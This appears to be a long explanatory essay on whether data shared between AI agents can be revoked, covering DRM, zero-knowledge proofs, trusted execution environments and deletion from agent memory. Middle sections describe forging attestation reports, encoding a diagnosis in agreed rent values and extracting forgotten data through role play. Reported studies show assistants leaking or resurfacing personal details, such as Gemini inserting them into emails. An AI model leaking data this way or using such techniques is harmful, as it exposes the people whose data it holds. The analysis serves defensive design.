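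Such controls can fail even when nobody attacks them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that in January 2026 Microsoft found its Copilot Chat assistant was summarising emails marked confidential, even though companies had set rules to prevent this. The fault affected users' sent and draft folders, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Microsoft had deployed a fix. Microsoft makes both the labels and the assistant, whereas Ana's conditions would have to pass between products from different companies, which gives more opportunities for the same kind of mistake.

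### Denuvo goes to court

As their locks failed, sellers also relied on laws against breaking them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in the United States in 1998, prohibits bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools for doing so. This applies even if the lock is weak. Britain and the EU have similar rules.

In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in a federal court in California, over 26 games. It doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it couldn't sue for infringement. But Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* explains that the DMCA lets anyone harmed by the breaking of a digital lock sue. Denuvo argues that cracks damage its business of selling protection to publishers.

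The company first had to find out whom it was suing. On 16 October the court allowed it to demand account details from the chat service Discord, the forum site Reddit, and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no email address, phone number or internet address for the account. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for seven accounts, with seven email addresses and billing or login data pointing to several countries, including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Somebody had deleted one of those accounts on the day the court approved the demands.

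By late November Denuvo had neither a name nor an address for voices38. It asked for 90 more days, until 15 March according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). It planned to pursue email companies, internet providers and cryptocurrency records. Meanwhile voices38 kept releasing cracks, including one for *Phantom Blade Zero* a few days before Van der Sar's report.

So far, Denuvo's lawsuit has apparently deterred some others but has not stopped voices38, the person it named. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that a group called DenuvOwO announced it was stopping after Denuvo went to court. Even if voices38 never appears in court, Denuvo could win a default judgment, which would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed.

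Ana's legal position is almost the reverse of Denuvo's. Denuvo has evidence of the cracking because the cracks are public, but it doesn't know who did it. Ana knows who Ben is, but may never find out whether he kept her diagnosis.

Anti-circumvention law probably wouldn't help her much in any case. It protects locks on copyrighted works, and copyright doesn't cover facts or short strings such as a diagnosis, a door code or a sum of money. The photograph is copyrighted, but the rights may belong to whoever took it. Also, in the original talks, her agent sent all four items as plain messages, so Ben had no lock to break. Other laws deal with personal data more directly.

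### One receiver instead of millions

The three kinds of sender need different things from a lock:

| | Game publisher | Company recalling a document | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Anyone who buys the game | Named staff and business partners | Ben, and anyone he forwards it to |
| Who might break the lock | A few experts, on behalf of everyone who wants the game | Perhaps one employee | Perhaps nobody |
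| How long the lock must hold | About twelve weeks | Until the document is out of date | For the diagnosis, the rest of her life |
| What a single leak can do | Cost up to about a fifth of the game's revenue | Anything from nothing to serious damage | Reveal a fact she can't change |

Ana has only one receiver to deal with instead of millions. This is a large advantage, and it is the main reason DRM's failures don't show that a similar lock would fail for her.

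Ana could lose much of that advantage if the lock were a popular product. Nobody would write software for her alone, so her agent would use whatever millions of other agents used. Experts would have reasons to attack it that had nothing to do with her, and Ben could use any tool they published. Separate keys for each sender wouldn't prevent this if the weakness were in the software that enforced the rules.

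The lock would also have to work for much longer than a publisher needs. After a crack, a publisher can strengthen the protection and sell another game, but Ana can't replace her medical history. An arrangement in which Ben's own machine never gets the key would protect her diagnosis better. Grothe and colleagues left open whether trusted hardware could stop an authorised reader from leaking decrypted content, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) attempts to do that.

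## Letting the other agent use data it never keeps

Ben's agent may be able to act on Ana's data without keeping a readable copy. Often it needs only an answer that Ana's agent can work out, so the data can stay with her. When an answer isn't enough, the two agents could negotiate inside a sealed part of a computer, where Ben's agent could read Ana's diagnosis but take away only the result of the negotiation.

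### Answers in place of records

Ben's agent needs to know only that Ana needs step-free access to judge whether the room suits her. That still reveals something about her health, but many conditions could explain it. If she later withdraws permission, Ben has to erase only that general requirement, not a diagnosis.

Ben might want evidence, perhaps because several applicants have asked for the ground floor. Ana has a signed letter from her clinic, but it names her illness. She can't simply delete that line, because the clinic's digital signature covers the whole text and would no longer be valid. Selective disclosure gets around this by letting her show some entries of a signed document and hide the rest. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define an internet standard for it. In Ana's case it would work like this:

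1. The clinic divides the letter into entries, such as her name, her diagnosis and her housing need. It adds a random string to each entry and computes a hash of the result.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives Ana the list, the entries and the random strings.
3. Ana's agent sends Ben's agent the signed list and two entries, her name and her housing need, with their random strings.
4. Ben's agent hashes the two entries, finds both results on the list and checks the clinic's signature.

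The diagnosis appears on the list only as a hash. The random string stops Ben's agent from finding the diagnosis by hashing the names of common illnesses until one matches. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a paper on identity for AI agents, describes credentials that can also prove a derived fact, such as that someone is at least 18, without revealing the data behind it.

Somebody still has to choose which entries to send, and language models are unreliable at this. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 pairings of agents, each with a long file of facts about its own user. One agent shared 46% of the facts its task required and 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld. Another shared 25% of the required facts and 0.8% of those it should have withheld. None of the seven models combined high usefulness with low leakage, and leakage rose up to threefold when conversations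 went from one turn to six. These were open models of modest size, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, Ana would be safer if a simple program held the letter and released only the entries she had approved, so that the agent in the conversation never had the diagnosis.

### Proving that a number is high enough

Agents also give away price limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate for simulated users, and they disclosed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu also tested a simple rule-based negotiator, which won 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating its limit, its gain fell to zero. This result was certain because the opponent was scripted to offer exactly the limit once it was disclosed, and many real opponents would exploit the disclosure less fully.

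Ana's agent could instead prove that she can pay the rent Ben asks without revealing her ceiling. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which agents exchange such proofs. His example is a trading order that must stay below a cap. Ana's case reverses the comparison, since her ceiling *v* must be at least the rent *p*:

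```
C            =  v·G + r·H
C − p·G      =  (v − p)·G + r·H
```

G and H are fixed public values, and *r* is a random number that only Ana's agent knows. C is a commitment, which hides *v* but prevents Ana's agent from later claiming it contained a different number. Ben's agent knows *p*, so it can compute a commitment to *v* − *p* from C itself. Ana's agent then proves that the number hidden in this new commitment lies between zero and about four billion. If *v* were smaller than *p*, the subtraction would wrap around to a number far above that range, and the proof would fail.

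In Gopalakrishna's tests, making such a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0 millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle. EU law already names zero-knowledge proofs as a technology for the European digital identity wallet, which is meant to let people prove facts about themselves without showing the underlying data.

The main weakness is that a proof concerns the number Ana's agent committed to, which may not be the true one. A bank could certify her income, but nobody can certify the most she would be willing to pay, so a proof about her ceiling gives Ben little more than her agent's "yes". Gopalakrishna calls this problem the source-integrity gap. For numbers that have an official source, he proposes closing it with signed evidence that a known program read the number there, but he has tested this only with a simulated signing authority. Proofs also need precise criteria, so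 they work for "can pay £800", which reduces to arithmetic, but not for "would be a considerate flatmate".

### How answers add up

Suppose Ben's agent knows only that Ana's ceiling lies somewhere between £400 and £1,040, a range of £640. It can halve the range with each question:

| "Would she pay at least ...?" | Answer | What Ben's agent then knows |
|---|---|---|
| £720 | Yes | £720 to £1,040 |
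| £880 | Yes | £880 to £1,040 |
| £960 | No | £880 to £960 |
| £920 | No | £880 to £920 |
| £900 | Yes | £900 to £920 |
| £910 | No | £900 to £910 |

Six questions are enough to locate the ceiling within £10, because:

```
questions  =  log₂(range / precision)  =  log₂(640 / 10)  =  6
```

Even perfect proofs don't prevent this, because the answers themselves leak information. Ana's agent must limit how many questions it answers about any one fact. With two answers, Ben's agent could only narrow the figure to a £160 range. Ben could get around the limit by asking again under another name or sharing answers with another landlord. Ana's diagnosis could leak the same way, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities.

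Ordinary bargaining also reveals information. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a budget of about $3,000, even if cryptography protects the number. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, software that saw only the offers and their timing estimated the hidden budget to within 5% of the range about 82% of the time. Adding random variation to the offers cut this to between 33% and 40%, while the success rate of the negotiations fell from 97% to 90%. The simulation made the attack fairly easy, because offers followed a fixed formula that ended at the true budget. It also favoured the defence, because the software had been trained on offers without the random variation.

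An agent can even reveal a limit that nobody gave it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of a described person, such as a consultant who travels a lot. A second model read the conversation and estimated the most this person would pay. For every extra $100 in the limit the researchers intended for the person, the estimate rose by about $100. When they instead gave the agent a confidential budget and no description, the estimate rose by only $21 for every extra $100. Ana's agent might therefore reveal less about her ceiling if she gives it a number and leaves out her job and savings, though it would then know less about what she wants.

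Answering questions has a drawback for Ben too, since he may not know what to ask. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) imagine a buyer who obtains proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. He thinks he is buying a forklift but receives an elephant. If he had seen it, he would have known to ask how much water it drinks. They therefore propose that the buyer's agent examine the whole thing in a place it can't carry anything out of.

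### How a sealed computer identifies itself

The other agent can use the data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the processor keeps a program's memory separate from everything else on the machine and, in most designs, encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. Like digital rights management, a TEE uses hardware at the receiver's end to enforce the sender's limits, but with a TEE Ben never sees the data on his screen.

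Before Ana's agent sends anything, it has to know that it is dealing with a real TEE that runs the right program. Remote attestation provides the evidence. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes the roles involved, and for Ana the exchange might go as follows:

1. Somebody publishes the code of the negotiation program. Ana's side reads it, or relies on an auditor who has, and computes its hash, known as its measurement.
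2. A server loads the program into a TEE. The processor computes the measurement of what it has loaded.
3. Ana's agent sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The hardware then signs a report that contains the measurement, the version of the chip's own software, the random number and a fingerprint of the program's public key.
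5. Ana's agent checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the measurement matches its own, that the random number is the one it sent and that the chip's software is up to date.
6. It encrypts the diagnosis with the program's public key. Only the program inside that TEE can decrypt it.

The attestation report shows which code started, but not whether that code is safe. A program containing a line that emails the diagnosis to Ben would still produce a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the code. That is feasible for a short program that controls what goes in and out, but nobody can read a language model's billions of numbers that way. The short program therefore has to restrict what the model can release.

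### Negotiating where nothing is kept

Stephenson and colleagues wanted to solve the disclosure paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, but once he has seen it he has no need to pay. Inventors who foresee this keep quiet, so some useful deals never happen. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can later discover and prove a breach.

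In their proposal, an inventor and an investor each send an agent into a TEE:

1. The investor gives his agent a budget that it can't exceed, and the inventor gives hers the invention.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either agent leaves, or an agreed time runs out, the TEE deletes the session and shuts down.

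Suppose the invention is worth £100,000 with the investor's help and £40,000 without it. Under the model, the inventor discloses nothing in an ordinary negotiation and keeps her £40,000, while the investor gets nothing. In the TEE they can safely share the extra £60,000. An equal split leaves her with £70,000 and him with £30,000, so both have a reason to take part. Real agents will sometimes misjudge the price. The budget limits how much the investor can overpay, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low.

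Ana is in a similar position, although she isn't selling her diagnosis. She has to disclose something before a deal, and the disclosure harms her if no deal follows. Inside a TEE, her agent could reveal the diagnosis and the £900, while Ben's revealed his floor plans and the lowest rent he would take. The program would release either "viewing on Saturday, £850 a month" or nothing. If Ana withdrew her permission during the talks, her agent would leave and the data would be deleted. This would work even if Ben were unwilling to help, provided the hardware stays secure, because neither his agent's long-term memory nor its provider's ordinary logs would ever have contained the data. Once a deal releases data, however, Ben has an ordinary copy of it.

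Stephenson and colleagues accept that hardware can fail. They suggest splitting a secret among TEEs run by different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach has a chance *p* of coming to light and the penalty is *C*, they calculate that collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

```
k · C · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ
```

With one provider and a 50% chance of detection, this limit equals the penalty. If three providers must collude, it rises to 21 times the penalty. The calculation uses the data's value to the colluders, which helps Ana because a cloud company could hardly make money from one stranger's diagnosis. But a service that handled a million people's diagnoses would be worth attacking for all of them, so the calculation should then use their combined value.

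### What changes when a player can forget

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have learned. Schlegel and Sun drop this assumption by adding an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. The other players can see that somebody has taken it. If they could not check a promise to forget, they would have no reason to behave differently because of it. In practice, attestation would provide this check.

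The pill resolves Arrow's paradox slightly differently from the TEE proposal. The buyer pays first, then inspects the information. If he doesn't want it, he gets his money back only after he has forgotten the information.

Forgetting can also benefit the person who does it. Imagine a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the goods at some amount between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely, and wants one item each day. If the shopkeeper remembers, the customer knows that buying today will bring a higher price tomorrow, so he may hold back. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun describe, the shopkeeper charges £30 on the first day. On the second day he charges £60 if the customer bought and £30 if he didn't. Customers who value the item at £60 or more buy twice, and those between £30 and £60 buy only on the second day. A shopkeeper who forgets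 the customer overnight simply charges £50 each day:

```
remembers:  40% × (£30 + £60)  +  30% × £30  =  £45
forgets:    50% × (£50 + £50)                =  £50
```

Ben might also gain from an agent that verifiably forgets, because applicants would have less reason to hide what they can pay. That would give him a selfish motive to accept the TEE, whereas with usage control he would mostly be accepting restrictions for Ana's benefit.

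But the shopkeeper gains at his customers' expense. Those who value the item at £60 or more pay £100 over the two days instead of £90, and those who value it below £50 get nothing. Forgetting can also be a bargaining tactic. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet buyer visibly takes the pill so that he can't keep track of how long he has been haggling. The seller sees that waiting won't wear him down and accepts the low offer. So an agent that forgets Ana won't necessarily offer her a better rent.

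### What still gets out

Ben learns whether the talks succeeded. If he told his agent to accept any rent of £800 or more, and price was the only obstacle, he can infer from a failure that Ana wouldn't pay £800. He can then start a new session with a different minimum. Six sessions would let him run the same search as six direct questions, even if the TEE deleted everything after each session. The program therefore has to limit repeat sessions between the same two people, so it has to keep a record that they have negotiated before.

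The outcome can also carry a hidden message. Suppose Ben's agent may propose any rent between £500 and £1,000, down to the penny. Ben could give it a list beforehand that matches each of the roughly 50,000 possible rents to a different illness. If Ana had the illness matched to £731.46, the agent would try to agree on that rent, and Ben could look up the illness. If the program allowed only multiples of £25, there would be 21 possible rents, which could distinguish at most 21 groups of illnesses. An honest agent would lose little from the coarser prices.

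Requests to outside services, such as a search for step-free routes, still carry information out of the TEE. The language model also has to run inside the TEE, or the agent will send the diagnosis to the model's provider. Running the model there is practical, since Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which the protected mode of a recent AI chip slowed models by less than 7%.

A TEE can help more with some of Ana's four items than with others, because it can't hide a fact from a person who needs to use it himself. Ben's agent can weigh the diagnosis and the rent ceiling without Ben seeing them, but Ben has to read the door code to open her door, and he has to see the photograph if its purpose is to show him who she is.

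### Whether agents respond sensibly to attestation

A TEE is useful only if agents disclose more when the evidence is good and less when it is bad. In March 2026, Bottazzi and Park tested this in *Security awareness in LLM agents* with ten models, each acting as an inventor's agent answering an investor's question. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four versions of the evidence, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

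| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the check fails | 0.091 |

Disclosure rose by almost half when Ben's agent merely told Ana's that the conversation was sealed. Some models acted on this bare claim, although anybody could have typed it. A passing check added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the bare claim.

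No run took place in a real TEE, and the "check" was a line of text that a tool returned. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign of confidence in the environment, though a cautious agent might withhold details even in an environment it considers safe. Still, their earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy suggests the same conclusion. They expected players who could negotiate in a sealed setting to form more alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones.

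Ana can avoid much of this problem by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, check the attestation's signature and measurement and load the diagnosis only if both are correct. This program would control disclosure as Munirathinam's small program controlled stopping. Once inside, the agent could still share too little, and Ana might lose the room as a result, but this would not expose her diagnosis.

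### Breaking into the hardware

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a determined hobbyist could defeat the leading TEEs. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack needs physical access to the machine. It works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same place in memory the same way, so repeated patterns reveal information.

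The team extracted the secret keys used for attestation from fully updated Intel machines and could then use them to sign a report for a program that had no protection. If Ben did this, Ana's agent would receive a validly signed report and send the diagnosis to an ordinary computer, where he could read it. The team also broke the protection of what were then AMD's newest server processors.

Neither manufacturer treated this as a fault to repair. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice on its security pages, that the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory. Sakurai considers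 it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

The manufacturers' position makes sense for a guarded data centre, where the building's owner keeps strangers away from the servers. But many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the machine's operator, and for them the excluded attack matters most.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to support AMD's current type of TEE. They used only software, without physical access. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and firmware. With the secret, he can forge reports that show any firmware version, so checking for the latest update no longer protects Ana. AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because the attack begins with a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. Ana's agent can protect itself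 by refusing attestations from Milan chips.

### Who holds the machine

These attacks make the premise about copying apply again. If the TEE is in a server under Ben's desk, he can open the case and attack it with equipment that costs about as much as a month or two of rent. If it is in a large company's data centre, he would have to get past the company's guards. But an ordinary attestation looks the same in both cases. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

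They propose adding a report from a second security chip, the trusted platform module, whose certificate the cloud company issues. Their protocol ties the two reports together so that both must come from the same physical machine. Otherwise Ben could run the program at home and get the second report from a server he rents. They built a version on Google's cloud. The protocol relies on the assumption that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

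Sakurai's design doesn't need the second chip. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that manages the machine signs its own certificate for that identifier, and Ana's agent checks that the identifier in this certificate matches the processor's. If Ben presents the organisation's certificate with an attestation from his own machine, the identifiers won't match. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also cancel a certificate when it sells a machine, without waiting for the manufacturer.

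Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD gives cloud companies a signing key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person before it is added, and they must approve each addition by majority vote. This process is slower and more expensive, but it means Ana's agent doesn't have to rely on one organisation's claim about where the machine is.

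All these schemes replace trust in Ben with trust in whoever guards the machine. They help less against an attack through software, since the attacker doesn't have to be in the building. They also leave Ana exposed to a dishonest employee of the cloud company. Still, a company with no interest in Ben's room is a better guardian than Ben. If his agent runs on a computer at home, only Ben can vouch for where it is, so Ana's agent should keep the diagnosis to itself and answer a few questions instead.

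## Deleting received data from an agent's memory

In the original talks, Ana's agent sent the diagnosis in plain text, with no lock and no sealed computer, so she now depends on Ben to delete it. Even if he thinks her withdrawal is fair and wants his agent to keep nothing about her illness, he may fail, because much of what an agent remembers about a person is text the agent wrote itself.

### How one message becomes many memories

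*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory software such as the open-source package mem0 builds its store. When a message arrives, the software looks up related memories and gives them to a language model, along with the new message and a few recent messages. The model writes new memories, and the software stores an embedding of each so it can find them later. Those memories appear in later prompts, and the model writes further memories from them.

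Ana's diagnosis might spread like this:

1. On Monday morning Ben's agent receives the message with the diagnosis and saves it.
2. The model extracts two facts from it: the name of Ana's illness, and that she needs the ground floor.
3. On Monday evening it summarises the day's applicants. The summary mentions the illness.
4. On Wednesday Ben asks for help with an email to the landlord. The software retrieves Monday's summary, and the model writes a new note about which applicants need changes to the bathroom.
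5. On Friday it writes a profile of the flat search from the earlier summaries. It never sees Ana's message, but the illness is in the profile.

Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, sort the records in an agent's memory into evidence (the original messages), facts, and abstractions such as profiles. They warn that a claim in a profile can stay active after the conversation that supported it is removed.

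Ameur and colleagues measured how often details from messages are copied into a model's memories. They gave a small model 2,795 messages from long conversations, and it wrote 967 memories. They had planted 35 secrets in the messages, such as a new door code, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into its memories. A larger model, given more conversations, copied 60 of 71.

Even with a short context window, information can still affect a model's replies after the message that contained it has left the window. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a model whose context includes only the last five messages of a chat. The user says at the start that he lives in Paris. By his fourth message, that statement is no longer in the context, but the model's reply still reflects where he lives because one of its earlier answers mentioned it.

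Ohrimenko therefore proposes a strict definition of deletion. To delete a message *m*, the software must also delete every reply the model wrote with *m* in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on:

```
Dep(m)  =  {m}  ∪  Dep(m′)   for every m′ written with m in its context
```

Under this definition, deleting Ana's message also means deleting the two facts, Monday's summary, Wednesday's note and Friday's profile. This will delete some harmless text too, because a model doesn't use everything in its context. But nobody has to judge whether someone could infer an illness from a sentence about bathrooms.

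### What happens when Ben deletes the message

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, compared ways of deleting. They planted random codes in 50 chat histories, let the software build its memory, deleted the codes by various methods and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the model, they recovered this share of the codes:

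| What the software deleted | Memory of full messages | Memory of extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The code in the original message | 0% | 21% |
| The code in the original message and in everything derived from it | 0% | 0% |

If the memory held extracted facts, deleting the original made no difference to recovery. Rewriting the derived text from the cleaned messages, removing it, and blacking out the code in it each brought recovery to zero.

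The 21% is probably too low for a diagnosis, because a model that extracts key facts about a person is more likely to include an illness than a meaningless code. The zeros may also be too optimistic, because Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies of the code. They point out that people usually want to delete facts that a model can paraphrase, and an exact search would miss the paraphrases.

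Copies also survive in places Ben can't see. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0 60 messages, some containing secrets, and then used its own search and delete functions to remove everything about the secrets. Mem0 deleted 20 memories, but six secrets remained in its history file, which keeps the old text of each deleted memory.

### What happens when Ben asks his agent to forget

Ben may write "forget what Ana told you about her health" instead of looking for a delete button. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested requests like this in October on six memory systems with up to three language models each. They wrote 50 long dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something, and a control version of each dialogue in which small talk replaced the requests. Without the control, a system that had never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it on request.

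To pass, a system had to have stored the fact, stop giving it after the request, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn a similar fact later. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed none. The standard is demanding, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. But the memory systems also did badly on the simplest part, answering that the information was no longer available. The best gave that answer 41% of the time, and several gave it less than 10% of the time.

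Most of the systems failed because the deletion request never changed the stored records. The simplest system saved "forget my address" as another message. Another compressed each stretch of conversation into notes and never edited them afterwards. LangMem did delete data, but with one of the language models it deleted too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. The extraction attempts were often simple, such as asking indirectly or proposing a role play, and no system resisted more than 36% of the attempts.

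So Ben should use his provider's deletion controls instead of a chat message. Those work better, though not completely. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five commercial assistants in June and July. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, fed the details to new accounts in ordinary conversations and in pasted text, and then deleted all chats and all saved memories. After waiting 48 hours, because providers say that deletion takes time to spread, they asked about the details again. The assistants still gave the right detail in this share of their answers:

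| Assistant | Correct details after full deletion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The surviving details included medical conditions. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual values so that a correct answer would be unlikely to be a guess. Unusual values are harder to find for details like relationship status, so chance may explain some of the lowest figures. The study used only free accounts. Still, even if Ben is willing to delete everything his provider allows, he can't assume that the diagnosis is gone.

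He also can't rely on his agent's memory page to show everything there is to delete. When Jarin and colleagues asked assistants about each detail separately, the assistants revealed on average about 21 percentage points more of the details than their memory pages displayed. After ordinary conversations, the memory pages of Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details, although both assistants had stored some.

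These leftover details could reach other people. In a separate test, run before any deletion, Jarin and colleagues prompted Gemini to send emails. Gemini included 59 of the details at least once, though nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. Ben's agent could likewise include leftover details in its next email to the landlord.

### When the agent can work out the diagnosis again

Suppose Ben's provider fixes all of this, and a request to forget the diagnosis removes the message and everything derived from it. The argument that revocation can't bind a receiver has a fourth premise, that conclusions persist even when every copy is gone. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this premise. It tested whether an agent could infer a deleted secret from records that never stated it.

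Imagine that Ben's agent also has three notes about Ana, each from a different conversation:

- A: She can't manage stairs.
- B: She goes to the neurology clinic on Tuesdays.
- C: She asked whether the fridge has room for injection pens.

Suppose, for illustration, that no single note reveals the illness but that any two of them do. Zhang and colleagues call each such combination a sufficient set. Here the sufficient sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. A cut is a group of notes that includes at least one from every sufficient set. Deleting B alone isn't a cut, because A and C still give the answer, but deleting A and B is. In their notation, deleting a set of records *X* forgets a secret if:

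```
D ⊆ X    and    X ∩ S ≠ ∅  for every sufficient set S
```

D is the set of records that state the secret directly. Deletion must remove all of D, but only enough of the other evidence that what remains can't be combined to reveal the secret.

The researchers wrote 456 secrets into fifteen simulated histories, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life. A typical secret had eight pieces of evidence in eight different conversations, which formed about sixteen sets that were each enough to reveal it. The fewest deletions needed to break every set averaged three and never exceeded five. They tested five memory designs with four language models and measured recovery of the secrets in two ways.

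Native recovery is how often the system answers a question about the secret correctly when it searches its own memory in the usual way. Residual recovery is how often the same model answers the same question correctly when it is directly given all the surviving records that came from the evidence or from the original disclosure. If native recovery is low and residual recovery is high, the memory still supports the conclusion, but the system's search isn't finding the right records.

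| What the software deleted | Residual recovery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94–100% |
| The disclosure and everything derived from it | 85–99% |
| Ten more messages, and their derived records, chosen by a language model from twenty candidates | 39–76% |

The ten extra deletions were at least twice as many as any secret required, but they fell short, mainly because the software found its candidates by searching for text similar to the request. In one case, a user asked the assistant to forget that his company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. One record named the firm, another its owner, another the owner's husband, and another his job. Few of them used the words of the request, so only two of the relevant messages were among the twenty candidates, and the secret could still be inferred after both were deleted. Deleting all twenty candidates helped little in tests on about a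 third of the secrets, leaving 43% to 72% of those recoverable, depending on the memory design and model. Choosing the ten from sixty candidates instead of twenty worked better.

Deletion looks much more effective when measured by native recovery, which counts only what the system itself can answer. In the simplest design, which stores each message separately, the system could answer about 10% of the questions after the ten extra deletions, but 41% to 46% of the secrets were still recoverable from its records. If Ben checks by asking his agent what is wrong with Ana, it may truthfully find nothing, but a differently worded question next month could lead it to combine the same notes.

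These results support the premise, with two qualifications. First, Zhang and colleagues designed each trail of evidence to reveal its secret, and they leave open how often real memories contain such trails. Ana has dealt with Ben for a few days, so her trail is probably shorter than one built up over three months. Second, the users in the study wanted to keep the rest of their memories, whereas Ben could delete everything about Ana now that the talks have failed. That would remove notes A, B and C, but it would miss records that don't name her, such as the landlord's email about fitting a handrail "for your Tuesday applicant".

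The benchmark also doesn't cover conclusions that the agent has already acted on, such as the higher rent for Ben's room.

### Linera: destroying one key to erase every descendant

Inference from other records is a problem of what else the agent knows. For copies and derived records, Ameur and colleagues have a much stronger solution, which they call Linera. It encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from. Applied to Ana's diagnosis, it works as follows:

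1. When her message arrives, the software gives it a random number, called a tag. It computes a key from the tag and a master key, and encrypts the message with it.
2. When the model writes Monday's summary, the software lists as the summary's parents everything that was in the model's context, including Ana's message.
3. It mixes the parents' keys with a fresh value from the master key. The result is the summary's key.
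4. Friday's profile has Monday's summary as a parent, so its key depends on the summary's key and, through that, on the key to Ana's message.
5. When Ben asks his agent to forget the message, the software alters the master key so that it can still compute the value for every tag except that one.
6. Without the key to Ana's message, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the profile. Both become unreadable wherever they are, including in old backups, and the software didn't have to find them.

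In symbols, with F for the function that turns a tag into a value and H for the mixing:

```
key(message)  =  F(master, tag of message)
key(summary)  =  H( keys of all parents,  F(master, tag of summary) )
```

The last term lets Ben forget a single summary without losing the messages behind it.

Step 5 relies on a puncturable function. Picture a tree with the master key at the root. Hashing it in two different ways gives two branches, hashing each of those gives four, and so on down to the leaves, which are the values for individual tags. With three levels there are eight leaves, numbered 000 to 111. To destroy leaf 101, the software keeps three pieces and throws the root away:

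| Piece it keeps | Leaves it can still compute |
|---|---|
| Branch 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| Branch 11 | 110, 111 |
| Leaf 100 | 100 |

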